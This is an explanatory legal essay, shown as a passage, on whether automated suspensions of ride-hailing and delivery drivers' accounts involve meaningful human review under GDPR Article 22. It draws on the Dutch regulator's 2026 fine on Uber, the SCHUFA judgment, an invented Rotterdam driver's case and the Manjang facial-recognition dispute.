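# Meaningful human involvement in automated account suspensions that cut off access to work

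## How platforms suspend accounts and why the law asks for a human

Ride-hailing and delivery platforms use software to decide who may work through their apps. A *deactivation* closes or blocks a worker's account so that the worker cannot accept jobs. It can be permanent or temporary. A temporary deactivation, which lasts for a set period or until a check is complete, is usually called a *suspension*. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, restricts the use of software alone to make decisions this serious. Platforms often answer that their staff review the cases, and much of the legal dispute is about what that review must involve. The standard is *meaningful human involvement*, which means that a person with the power to change the decision assesses the case.

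### From trip data to a blocked account

A suspension starts with data that the platform already holds. Uber's privacy notice for drivers and delivery people (Uber, 2026) lists the phone's precise location, including while the app runs in the background, the time, distance and addresses of each trip, customers' ratings, cancellation rates, and readings of speeding and harsh braking. Uber also keeps passengers' complaints and collects selfies, which it compares with the profile photo to confirm that the driver is the account holder. Some of the practices in the notice do not apply in Europe because of data protection law.

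Software then picks out cases, sometimes by applying a simple rule. Under Uber's *Colorado Deactivation and Suspension Policy* (2026), which state law makes enforceable as part of the driver's contract, a driver can lose access when the average of their last 500 ratings falls below the city's minimum. A driver can also lose access when a document expires. Other flags come from comparing one worker with the rest. ConductAtlas, a website that keeps copies of platforms' terms, reproduces Uber's description of fraud tools that look for patterns "that vary significantly from typical user behavior". Under the Colorado policy, a pattern of delivery trips that take much longer than the GPS estimate, and longer than other deliveries in the same city, counts as time-on-trip fraud.

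A comparison of this kind measures how unusual a trip was. Uber's policy, though, prohibits *deliberately* increasing the time or distance of a trip, and a GPS trace does not show whether the driver meant to do so. A driver who pads the fare and a driver who goes around a closed bridge can produce the same trace. Identity checks have a similar gap. A selfie may fail because someone else is driving, or because the light was bad or the account holder's appearance has changed since the profile photo. The practical case for involving a human, separate from the legal one, is that somebody has to find out what happened.

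A platform may block a driver before sending any message. Uber's slides *Driver access to the platform* (2023) state that in fraud cases drivers "may be suspended and then informed of their violation". In Colorado, Uber promises a warning whenever possible but reserves the power to remove access without one, for instance for legal or safety reasons. There is a fair argument for acting quickly when the selfie shows the wrong face, since every further trip may put a passenger in a car with someone nobody has screened. The argument is much weaker for a suspected detour, where the immediate harm is a few euros on a fare that the platform can refund.

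After a temporary block, the platform either restores the account or makes the deactivation permanent. Uber states that it detects fraud through "automated and manual systems, including reviews by fraud specialists". That wording leaves unclear whether a specialist reviews the case before the block or days later.

The last stage is a complaint or appeal. A deactivated driver in Colorado has 30 days to appeal and may submit a written account, dashcam video or a police report. Uber promises to answer within 14 days, unless circumstances outside its control require longer. This process is poorly suited to short suspensions. Uber's general principle is that drivers should be able to request a review of decisions that remove access for more than seven days. Its Colorado terms provide an appeal against a "deactivation", which normally means a loss of access for at least three consecutive days.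 On that wording, a driver whom the software locks out from Friday evening to Sunday night may lose the best nights of the week and have no right to appeal. European terms may differ from these American ones, but an appeal that takes two weeks would give little protection against a two-day suspension under either.

A person may appear at several points along this route.

| Point in the process | What the person may do | Account already blocked? |
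|---|---|---|
| Design of the system | Choose the data, set the threshold, approve the model | No, but no individual case exists yet |
| Between flag and block | Assess the case and decide whether to block (*prior review*) | No |
| After a temporary block | Assess the case and lift or keep the block (*later review*) | Yes |
| Before permanent deactivation | Decide whether to close the account for good | Often |
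| Contact with customer service | Explain, record or forward a complaint | Yes |
| Appeal | Reconsider the decision with the driver's evidence | Yes |

A platform with staff at any one of these points can truthfully claim that people take part in its process, but only prior review guarantees that someone assesses the individual driver before the income stops. Customer service may not always involve a person, since Uber notes that it may use generative AI tools to provide it.

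### Why losing an account resembles losing a job

Someone who relies on one app for income loses that income when the account is suspended. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL notes that drivers with a blocked account can no longer make rides and generate revenue. The notice concerns the €825 million fine that the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), imposed on Uber in August 2026. A deactivation can also have wider effects than a dismissal, because Uber and other companies in the United States share information about drivers they have deactivated for the most serious safety incidents, so one closed account can lead to another. Uber describes such incidents as very rare.

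Suspension is most like dismissal when it is permanent, or when the worker has a car loan to pay and no second app. It is less like dismissal for a driver who can log in to another app the same evening, and a two-hour block is closer to a missed shift.

The two situations differ most in the law around them. Employment law across Europe generally requires an employer to have a reason for a dismissal and to give notice, and it lets the employee challenge the dismissal before a court or tribunal. Platforms usually treat their workers as self-employed, which often leaves them with little protection beyond a contract the platform wrote. *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making* (Clifford, Goldenfein and colleagues, 2023) describes the dispute over whether these workers are employees. Platforms have automated much of what a manager does, including assigning tasks, disciplining workers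 and setting pay. They argue that they still lack an employer's control, because workers choose their own hours and accept or refuse each task. Workers reply that automated management is control, so they are employees and entitled to the same protections.

That dispute can take years, and a driver without income cannot wait that long. Data protection law avoids it because its rights belong to the "data subject", meaning any person whom the data concern, employed or not. As Clifford and colleagues recount, European platform workers began to invoke this law alongside labour law, and drivers for Uber and Ola, a rival ride-hailing company, brought claims under it in the Amsterdam courts. Turki (2026), in *Digitaler Omnibus*, notes that Uber drivers also used the GDPR's right of access to their data to defend their rights as workers. The EU has since added a Platform Work Directive with rules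 for the sector.

Data protection law is an imperfect substitute for dismissal law. A court hearing a dismissal case examines whether the employer's reason was good enough, while a regulator applying the GDPR's rule on automated decisions mainly examines how the decision was made. A platform could fully comply with that rule by using a careful human reviewer with the authority to overturn decisions, and still remove a driver for reasons an employment tribunal would find weak.

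### Article 22 in plain words

The rule is Article 22 of the GDPR, but its origins predate the platforms. France restricted automated decisions about people in 1978, and the EU adopted a similar provision in 1995, though regulators and courts seldom applied it before the GDPR took effect in 2018.

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR* (Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna, 2022), a survey of more than 70 cases, divides this rule into three conditions, all of which must be met for it to apply.

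The rule applies only to decisions, not to steps that merely prepare them. Blocking an account is plainly a decision, while a flag that waits for a specialist's review looks like preparation. The Court of Justice of the European Union complicated this distinction in its December 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which concerned a German credit agency's scores. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, concludes from that judgment and national cases that an intermediate output can itself be the automated decision where it materially shapes what follows. A fraud score that staff routinely follow could therefore fall under the rule, even if an employee carries out the suspension.

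The decision must also be solely automated, meaning that no human is meaningfully involved in it, and its effect must be serious enough. Loss of income is the obvious example of a similarly significant effect, although it is harder to say whether an hour's suspension on a quiet morning qualifies than whether losing a weekend's work does.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether paragraph 1 is a prohibition or a right that a person has to invoke. If it were only a right to object, a platform could let its software block drivers' accounts until somebody complained, and the burden of objecting would fall on the people least able to carry it. The EU's data protection authorities read the paragraph as a prohibition. According to Mike, *SCHUFA* settled the question in their favour, so a platform needs a lawful basis before its software decides.

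Paragraph 2 permits a solely automated decision if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. The contract is the most natural basis for a platform to rely on, but the platform then has to show that automatic blocking is necessary for the contract, not just convenient or cheap.

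Paragraph 3 applies when a platform relies on contract or consent. The platform must protect the person's rights and interests, and at least let them obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Clifford and colleagues point out that a platform cannot escape these safeguards through its terms of service, because workers cannot sign them away. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain the safeguards. Paragraph 4 sets stricter conditions for sensitive data, which include biometric data used to identify someone, so it can matter for suspensions after a failed selfie check.

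This text may change, because the European Commission proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the amendments would recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed, and would make explicit that a platform may decide by software alone even where a human could have decided. The member states seem less keen. An early compromise draft in the Council appeared to drop the new structure for Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but talks with the European Parliament cannot start until Parliament agrees its own, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy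 concerns* explains. Until the two agree, the 2016 wording applies.

### Two jobs for a human

Article 22 leaves room for a human in two quite different capacities, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

One job of the human is to take part in the decision. If a fraud specialist studies the flagged trips, considers what else might explain them and then decides to block the account, the decision is not solely automated, so Article 22(1) does not apply and the platform needs no exception under Article 22(2). According to Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's summary of the regulators' guidelines, this person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and must review the case and consider other factors rather than simply approve the machine's output. In a number of the disputes in their survey, however, judges found that some human involvement, often limited,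 was enough to put the decision outside Article 22.

The other job is to review an automated decision afterwards. The software has lawfully decided alone under one of the exceptions, and the driver uses the right in paragraph 3 to ask for a person to review the decision. This reviewer is a safeguard, and the decision still counts as automated.

A platform that states that "a human reviews every appeal" has described only the review. As the article is structured, that review cannot make up for a missing exception. If automatic blocking was not necessary for the contract, no law authorised it and the driver did not explicitly consent, the software should not have made the decision, however good the appeal procedure is.

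### A driver blocked on a Friday evening

Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reported for Reuters that Uber had temporarily suspended drivers when its systems flagged them as having taken unnecessary detours to inflate fares. Ferhat, an invented example of such a driver, is self-employed in Rotterdam, uses one platform, and earns most of his money on Friday and Saturday nights.

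For two weeks, roadworks have closed a bridge on Ferhat's usual routes, but the platform's map still shows it as open. On Friday at 18:40, the software compares his recent trips with the estimated distances, marks nine of them as suspected detours and temporarily blocks his account, without anyone having seen the case. A message in the app mentions suspected fraud and invites him to respond, and within the hour he uploads the city's notice of the closure. On Monday morning, an employee opens his file. She can read the list of trips and add a comment, but she cannot restore his access. Without opening the notice, she writes "pattern consistent with detours" and forwards the file to another team. The account stays blocked, and the platform tells Ferhat that a member of staff has reviewed his case.

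The facts behind that last message could easily have been different. The employee might have seen the file at 18:30 on Friday, before the block, had a button that switched the account back on, or opened the notice and looked at a map. Whether the platform's claim of human involvement is justified depends on four questions: when the person got involved, what power she had, how carefully she reviewed the case, and how anyone outside the company could prove it, since Ferhat and the regulator see only the message.

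## Whether a review that begins after the suspension counts

The software blocked Ferhat's driver account on Friday evening, and an employee opened his file on Monday morning. Suppose she reviewed it carefully, reading the city's notice and checking a map, and had the power to restore his access. Can her review make the block a decision with meaningful human involvement, even though it began after he had lost access?

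The argument that it cannot has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The decision is the act that cuts off the worker's access.
2. A decision avoids being solely automated only if a person takes part in making it.
3. A person who first sees the case after the block took no part in the decision to block.
4. Therefore the decision to block was solely automated, however good the later review was.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, so a platform that relies on later review must dispute one of them. It can argue that the real decision comes later, when somebody rules on the suspected fraud, or that a person's involvement at any stage is enough. It can also accept the argument but reply that a short block is too minor for Article 22 to cover. That reply is the hardest to answer, and Uber's public response to its 2026 fine suggests this position.

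A solely automated suspension is still lawful if an exception in Article 22(2) covers it, and some laws let a platform suspend first when the risk is urgent.

### Which act is the decision

A platform could argue that it decides nothing until a specialist concludes that the driver cheated, and that the block is only a temporary measure until then. The GDPR does not define "decision", so its wording alone does not settle the question. The best guide is the *SCHUFA* judgment (*OQ v Land Hessen*, 2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to determine whether the "decision" was an early automated step or a later act by somebody else.

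SCHUFA supplies German lenders with scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving unfavourable information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. On that view, the score only helped prepare the lender's decision, and SCHUFA itself had made no decision that Article 22 could cover.

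The CJEU disagreed. It read "decision" broadly, partly because recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, provides that a decision "may include a measure". It also relied on the German court's finding that banks refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Since the score played a determining role, the Court held that calculating it was already a decision. It added that if only the bank's refusal counted, SCHUFA could escape the rule and would not owe the customer an explanation, and the bank generally would not have the information to give her one.

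A block is a simpler case than a score. OQ's score did her no harm until a bank acted on it, whereas Ferhat cannot accept a job from the moment the software blocks him. If calculating a score can be a decision because of what a bank will probably do with it, blocking an account must be one too. The specialist's ruling on Monday is a separate decision, and a platform can comply with Article 22 in making that ruling even if it breached the article when it blocked the account on Friday.

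The judgment has two limits that matter when a platform's staff act on a flag. First, the Court tied its warning about a gap in protection to a situation with three parties. A platform that flags, blocks and reviews its own drivers is one company and holds all the information itself, so the gap is smaller. Second, a commentary on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result owed much to the German court's description of banks drawing "strongly" on the score. Somebody would therefore have to establish that the platform's staff follow the flag nearly every time. Neither limit helps a platform whose software imposes the block.

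Seeing the file before the block is not always enough either, since a flag that staff routinely follow may itself count as the decision.

### Whether a person can join a decision already taken

Article 22 does not specify when a person must take part. The CJEU did not have to decide this in *SCHUFA*, because nobody disputed that software alone produced the scores. The argument for requiring human involvement before the suspension therefore depends mostly on the article's structure.

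The view that a later review turns an automated decision into a human one is hard to defend. A platform that relies on the contract exception must let the driver obtain human intervention. If providing that intervention meant the original decision no longer counted as solely automated, the platform would never have needed the exception, and the duty to provide a human would disappear.

*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives a phone line as an example of such a safeguard. Jane can call it to ask a human to reconsider an automated decision about her insurance contract. The person who answers may change the decision but had no part in making it.

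Article 22(1) is a prohibition, which also counts against letting a later review cure a breach. If it could, the lawfulness of a suspension would depend on whether the review team got to the file, and a driver who gave up and found other work would never find out whether the suspension was lawful.

A platform may answer that blocking by software and confirmation by staff form one continuous process, and that a process involving staff cannot be *solely* automated. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale (2021) studied decisions like this, where software handles some stages and people handle others. They describe five complications for Article 22, including how to determine where in the process the decision occurs. They expect courts and regulators to struggle to give clear, fair and consistent answers for many realistic systems.

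Their other complications mostly weaken the single-process defence. One is that a system may have adequate human input in general while leaving some people without it. A platform might have specialists check flags before accounts are blocked during office hours, but let the software act alone at night. It could then truthfully report that staff assess most cases first, even though nobody had assessed the case of a driver blocked on a Friday evening. Another is that automation early in a process can rule out later outcomes, despite human input. Even if Ferhat's reviewer restores his account on Monday, he will have lost the fares he would have earned on Friday and Saturday.

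Mireille Hildebrandt, reviewing the article for the online law journal Jotwell in 2022, thought perhaps the most significant complication was the law's focus on the final decision in a chain. That focus leaves out how earlier automated steps shape the choices of the person who decides last. For suspensions, this is a reason to expect review after the block to be weaker than review before it, even with the same reviewer. If the reviewer does nothing, the driver keeps working when the review comes before the block but stays without income when it comes after. To restore access, the later reviewer also has to go against a system that has already treated the driver as a suspect.

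Binns and Veale's pessimism is justified for many systems, such as a recruitment process with several rounds of scoring. An account block is easier to assess, because access ends at a particular minute and the platform's logs should show whether anyone had opened the case by then.

The remaining premise, that the later reviewer took no part in the decision to block, is almost true by definition, but it needs a qualification. If Ferhat's reviewer properly assesses the case on Monday and decides to keep the block, she has made a new decision, and his exclusion then rests on her judgement. From 18:40 on Friday until she decides, it rests on the software's decision alone. If she leaves the block in place without assessing anything, the software's decision continues. Later review can therefore usefully limit how long a driver is subject to a decision by software alone, but it cannot make the reviewer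 part of Friday's decision.

### The Dutch fine on Uber

The largest test of these ideas so far is the AP's decision of 17 August 2026, published on 21 August, to fine the Dutch company Uber B.V. and its American parent, Uber Technologies Inc., a total of €824,990,000. The conduct ran from 2018 to 2022, according to PPC Land's account of the AP's announcement, but Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) and The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions* give 2020 to 2022. The longer period is better supported because Sterling also gives it in a report for Reuters, which had reviewed the decision.

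The case began in France in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. It added to the complaint in 2021. The drivers objected to the information Uber gave them, to transfers of their data outside the EU, and to automated decisions that disconnected them. Because Uber's main European establishment is in the Netherlands, the AP led the investigation, and the CNIL worked with it on the evidence and the draft decision. Two earlier fines dealt with other parts of the dispute: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in July 2024 for the data transfers.

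The AP found that temporary blocks for suspected fraud and blocks for low customer ratings were both automated individual decisions. The fraud blocks covered the suspected detours and also drivers who seemed to have accepted trips without intending to complete them. Some summaries, including *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026), mention only permanent blocks for low ratings, but the CNIL lists both temporary and permanent ones. The CNIL gives the same ground for the fraud and ratings blocks, "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process".

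In the ratings cases, the AP evidently did not count passengers' ratings as human intervention. When Binns presented the multi-stage work at CIPIL, a law research centre in Cambridge, he listed three typical roles for automation: supporting a decision, sorting cases and consolidating human decisions. A rating system does the third. Hundreds of passengers each rate a driver, software combines the ratings, and the account closes when the average falls too low. None of those passengers decides whether the driver should go on working.

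The clearest statement on timing comes from Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, whom PPC Land quotes: "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." The word "first" fits the argument that human involvement must come before the suspension, but the quote comes from a press statement, which is a poor source for a legal test.

Uber's claim that people reviewed fraud cases before it permanently closed an account also offers some indirect support. If that is right, the AP classed the temporary fraud blocks as automated decisions even though Uber had human reviewers at a later stage. But neither the CNIL's notice nor the press coverage reports whether the AP considered support staff who entered a case after the block, or what it concluded about them, so these sources don't establish that the AP ruled that later review never counts. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) draws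 the lesson that human review must not be "a rubber stamp appended after the fact", but that is the Dutch news site's own reading of the case.

The AP also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. IO+ identifies the provisions as Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which require a company that makes such decisions to disclose that they exist and to give meaningful information about their logic and consequences. If a platform reviews suspensions only on request, the right to human intervention is of little use to drivers who don't know that the decision was automated or that they can request a review, because they are unlikely to ask for one.

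The law caps the fine at 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The AP put Uber's 2025 turnover at about €44.5 billion, which makes the ceiling roughly €1.78 billion and the fine about 1.85% of turnover. It is the second-largest fine under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023. The AP's published summary does not divide the amount between the automated decisions and the failure to inform, so it does not show how large the fine would be for an automatic temporary block alone.

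### Uber's reply, the appeal and the claims for compensation

Uber calls the fine disproportionate and disputes the findings. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. The AP found that software had permanently deactivated some drivers with low ratings, which Uber denies. Sterling reports Uber's position as that it had never automated permanent deactivations, while The Next Web, citing DutchNews, reports it as that Uber no longer permanently deactivates accounts through automated systems alone. These claims differ, though the difference may come from a journalist's paraphrase.

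An Uber spokesperson also said that the company ended its temporary fraud blocks, which it called waitlisting, in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022, Nairametrics reports. The AP agrees that the conduct has stopped. Uber adds that its current policies include human reviews and a way to dispute a suspension. These changes are relevant to how Uber treats drivers today, but they have no bearing on a finding about who made the decisions between 2018 and 2022.

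To show that the fine is excessive, Uber cites the 126 drivers in Europe it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. The fine comes to about €6.5 million for each of them, which does look absurd, but the count covers only one year of the period and one of the two grounds. It leaves out every driver whom the software temporarily blocked for suspected fraud. The French complaint alone represented more than 126 people, although not all of them necessarily lost their accounts. The AP has not published a total, so outsiders cannot tell whether the practice affected hundreds of drivers or many thousands.

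Uber has filed an appeal, according to PPC Land, and is still contesting the fines of 2023 and 2024. Reports of its defence suggest that the two kinds of block raise different issues, so Uber could win on the permanent deactivations and still lose on the temporary blocks. Uber and the AP disagree about the facts of the permanent deactivations for low ratings. Uber reportedly answers the complaint about temporary fraud blocks by saying they were short, which is an argument about how serious they were.

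A fine goes to the state, so drivers have to claim lost income separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group that had helped the French drivers obtain their data, told Reuters in August that it was preparing a class action against Uber for compensation.

A separate collective action in the Netherlands also relies on Article 22, but it challenges the software that sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, an extract from the summons, describes a claim for drivers in seven countries, including France and the United Kingdom, who have completed at least one trip since December 2020. It also includes a claim over transfers of data to the United States. Economists hired by the foundation provisionally estimate that 48% of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508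 a year. The extract includes no claim over suspensions, so a driver like Ferhat could not count on this action to recover pay for a lost weekend.

### Whether a temporary block is serious enough

A platform can admit that software alone imposed a block and still deny that Article 22(1) applies, because the provision covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. On this view, a temporary block is an interim step, like a bank holding an unusual card payment until the customer confirms it. The hold is a nuisance, but it is brief and also protects honest customers.

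The Amsterdam District Court accepted a version of this in March 2021, in a case that was otherwise mostly about what Uber's reviewers did. It held that a temporary automatic block did not significantly affect drivers because it had no long-lasting or permanent effect. The AP came to the opposite conclusion about Uber's temporary blocks, and the CNIL's notice gives the reason as the income drivers lose while they are blocked.

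The regulators have the stronger argument for most blocks. The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities list a prolonged or permanent impact as one of several alternatives, and a decision can also qualify because it significantly affects a person's circumstances or choices. Duration is also a poor measure of harm for people whose earnings vary from day to day. Suppose Ferhat drives only in the evenings, never on Sundays, and earns €640 in a normal week: €190 on Friday, €210 on Saturday and €60 on each of the other four evenings. A block from Friday at 18:40 until Monday at 09:00 costs him about €400, or more than 60% of his week's income. A block of the same length that starts on Monday evening costs him about €180.

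The Future of Privacy Forum (2022), which published Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna's survey, sums up the case law on significance as requiring a "multi-dimensional, case-by-case analysis". That is sensible for a court looking back at one driver's claim, but less helpful to a platform, which has to know whether its software may block someone before it knows how the case will turn out.

Another complication that Binns and Veale raise is whether a decision's significance depends on the effects it could have or only on those it did have. Suppose the software blocks two drivers at the same minute for the same reason, and a reviewer reaches one file within ten minutes and the other after five days. If only the actual effects count, the software made a lawful decision about one driver and an unlawful one about the other because of the order of the queue. If any possible effect counts, almost every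 block is significant, since almost any could go wrong and last for weeks.

*SCHUFA* suggests a position in between. The CJEU found the effect of a score significant because a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A court using the same method would ask how long a platform's blocks normally last, how much drivers lose and how often somebody reverses the blocks quickly. The chance of a quick reversal should count in the platform's favour only if it is real. If a team lifts mistaken blocks within half an hour, including at night and at weekends, the typical block has little effect on the driver. A promise to look into a block "as soon as possible" does not limit the effect in the same way, because the driver cannot tell whether to wait or look for other work.

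An earlier Dutch case suggests that even a provisional step can significantly affect someone. It concerned SyRI, a government system that combined data about residents to pick out possible welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) reports that the court found that merely submitting a risk report on someone had a significant effect in the sense of Article 22, although it had no legal effect. A blocked account stops the income at once, whereas a risk report leads at most to further investigation. The comparison is limited, because the court decided the case on the right to private life and left open whether SyRI made automated decisions.

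Some blocks are still too slight for Article 22. If a driver has to take a second selfie and the account reopens two minutes later, the District Court's reasoning seems right. But a driver whose selfies often fail may face such a block several times a week, and a regulator who assessed each one separately would never find a significant effect. It would be more realistic to assess them together, at least where the same fault in the same system causes them all.

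### Ferhat's case with three different reviewers

In one version of Ferhat's Friday, the software flags his trips but leaves his account open until a specialist has reviewed them. At 18:30 she sees that all nine suspected detours go around the same bridge, finds the bridge closure on the city's website and dismisses the flag. Ferhat keeps working and may never learn that he was flagged.

The reviewer could also get it wrong. If she studies the trips, misses the roadworks and blocks Ferhat, a person has made the decision and Article 22(1) does not apply. He then loses the same €400 by Monday morning, and he cannot use Article 22(3) to have a human look again, because that right covers only automated decisions. The rest of the GDPR still protects him, including its rules on accurate data and transparency. Prior review gives a driver a better chance of a correct decision, but a drawback of making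 Article 22 depend on who decided is that he has fewer rights under it when the reviewer is wrong.

In another version, the software blocks him at 18:40 and a specialist restores his access at 18:50. By the timing argument, the block was solely automated for those ten minutes. He has probably missed one fare, and if the platform reliably works at that speed, the effect is unlikely to be significant. But a platform that can review a file within ten minutes hardly needs to block first. The software could usually wait for the review, and the platform would risk only one more padded fare. Blocking first is easier to justify after a failed selfie check, because the driver may be someone else and could pick up a passenger within ten minutes.

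In the last version, the specialist reaches the file on Wednesday at 18:40, five days after the block. She has full authority, spends half an hour on the evidence, restores the account and apologises. By then Ferhat has lost about €520 of his usual €640 because of a decision that no person had looked at. The platform would need an exception under Article 22(2) for those five days, and her review would not provide one, however good it was.

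## Authority to restore access, and how management oversight differs from customer service

Every specialist in those versions of Ferhat's case could reopen his account. The employee who opened his file in the original story could not, yet the platform told him a member of staff had reviewed his case.

Under WP251, the European guidelines on automated decisions, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and it must come from someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision", who should consider all the relevant data. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats this wording and adds that a person's participation needs "a certain degree of relevance and capacity". Outside the EU, guidance from ADGM, a financial free zone in Abu Dhabi, similarly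 calls for reviewers to have the authority and competence to overturn a system's recommendation, and California's definition of human involvement also includes authority to change the decision.

The guidelines apply this test both to someone who takes part in the decision and to someone who reviews an automated decision at the driver's request. The reviewer must also thoroughly assess all the data, including anything the driver has sent. Ferhat's reviewer came too late to take part in Friday's decision, and because she could not restore his access, she did not give him the human intervention that Article 22(3) guarantees. Even if the contract exception allowed the automatic block, the platform would still have failed to provide a required safeguard.

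The guidelines do not bind courts or explain what authority consists of, but the AP has since published its own, more detailed guidance.

### What a reviewer needs in order to restore access

*Authority to restore access* means the power, in the company's rules and in practice, to reverse a deactivation without another person's permission. It includes at least formal power, discretion, system access and freedom from penalty.

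A reviewer has formal power if the company's rules allow them to reverse the decision. An outsider can check this fairly easily, because it should appear in a policy or job description. But formal power is easy to overrate, because a handbook may allow every agent to reverse "clear errors" while someone else decides which errors are clear.

The reviewer also needs discretion to depart from the software's criteria. Suppose the platform tells its staff to lift a detour block only if fewer than three trips ran more than 20% over the estimated distance. Ferhat has nine such trips. An agent who follows this instruction is repeating the software's test by hand, so she has the formal power to restore access but cannot use it for him, however well the city's notice explains his route. In the guidelines' example of a decision that is not solely automated, the person considers other factors before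 deciding.

Managers everywhere work within policies, and a platform can reasonably refuse to let each reviewer invent her own definition of fraud. But a policy can also settle what counts as proof of fraud. Suppose a driver loses his account for deliberately padding a fare. The reviewer still has to find out whether Ferhat did it deliberately, unless the policy also treats nine long trips as proof of intent, in which case she has nothing left to find out.

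The reviewer needs access to both the evidence and the tool that reopens the account. Companies have good reasons to restrict both, since location histories and selfies are sensitive data, but she needs to see the evidence to assess it. The restoration also has to last. If the platform's map still shows the bridge as open, the software may flag Ferhat's next trip and block him again on Tuesday. To prevent this, the reviewer must be able to make the software ignore that route or get somebody to correct the map.

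Finally, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the software without being penalized for it. An agent might have to close 60 files in an eight-hour shift, or one every eight minutes. Confirming a block takes her four minutes, but restoring an account takes 20 because she has to write a justification. Her supervisor also audits every restoration but none of the confirmations. Each restoration therefore uses up the time for two and a half files and exposes her to criticism. She will probably learn to avoid overruling the software, even though nobody has forbidden it. The EU's Platform Work Directive addresses this problem by protecting reviewers from dismissal and discipline for doing their job. A platform could also remove much of the pressure by allowing more time for restorations and auditing a sample of both outcomes.

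A regulator can test formal power and system access by asking an agent to reopen an account and watching. Discretion and freedom from penalty are harder to test, because they depend on instructions, targets and what happened to the last person who disagreed. A reviewer who has all four may still not use them, which became an issue in the Dutch litigation over Uber's fraud team in Krakow.

### Two functions that can share a job title

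In *management oversight*, someone responsible for the decision reviews it and can change it or the system behind it. In *customer service*, staff who deal with the worker explain the decision or record or forward a complaint, but do not decide the complaint.

Job titles don't reliably show whether someone performs management oversight or customer service. A "support specialist" who examines the evidence and can reopen the account is doing management oversight, while an "account integrity manager" who only sends drivers explanations of decisions made elsewhere is doing customer service. One person may do both in the same shift. The table describes the typical form of each function.

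| | Management oversight | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the decision? | The reviewer or her team | Another team, or nobody the worker can identify |
| What evidence do they see? | The data behind the flag and everything the worker has sent | Usually the account's status, a short reason for the block and the worker's messages |
| Can they restore access? | Yes | No |
| Can they correct the rule that caused the error? | Yes, or they can require the team that maintains it to act | No, though they may be able to report it |
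| To whom do they answer? | Someone responsible for whether suspensions are correct | Someone responsible for response times and customer satisfaction |

The authority formula in the guidelines covers the decision about one person, so a reviewer can satisfy it without any control over the rule that caused the error. If 40 drivers regularly take the same diversion as Ferhat, a reviewer who can only reopen accounts has to correct the same mistake up to 40 times, each time after the driver has lost income, and she may never hear about the drivers who don't complain. If she could also have the map corrected, she could prevent the same error from blocking other drivers.

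A good customer service agent can tell a suspended worker which document will help or explain a confusing message. The problem arises when a platform counts that conversation as a review.

Suppose Ferhat's complaint reaches an agent on Monday morning, and she replies within five minutes. She apologises, says she understands how stressful this must be, and tells him the decision is final. He might give her a good rating, but his account is still blocked.

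A different agent attaches the city's notice to the file, marks it as urgent and forwards it to the fraud team. A specialist there reads it and reopens the account on Tuesday at 15:00. By then Ferhat has lost the weekend and Monday evening, about €460 in all. The specialist provided the oversight, although the agent's careful forwarding made it possible.

An agent with authority would open the notice, check a map and restore the worker's access at 09:20 on Monday. His loss would stay at about €400. All three agents could send him the same message, "our team has looked into your account", and he could not tell from it which of them had the authority to restore his access.

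### Pa Edrissa Manjang's request for a human

In the mid-2010s, researchers spent nine months studying how Uber drivers experienced the company. They collected about 1,350 items from five online forums, along with interviews and drivers' emails with Uber's "community support representatives". They concluded that Uber's control over its drivers depended on unequal access to information and power. Uber has since changed its procedures, so the study cannot establish what its support staff are allowed to do today.

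A more recent British case documents in unusual detail how Uber's support teams handled one complaint. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier of African descent, began working for Uber Eats in November 2019. He brought race discrimination claims after losing his account in 2021.

*Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (Employment Tribunals, 2022) records Manjang's version of events. At 21:13 on 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him to say it had permanently suspended him for sharing his account. Shortly before midnight, another message said he had failed a facial recognition check. He denied sharing the account and wrote that the algorithm seemed to be racist. During the night he learned that his request had gone to the relevant team, and in the morning that the decision stood because of "continued mismatches". He asked for a human to review the photos. An agent called Ken then assured him that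 Uber would never discriminate, and said it had reviewed his account and was maintaining the deactivation.

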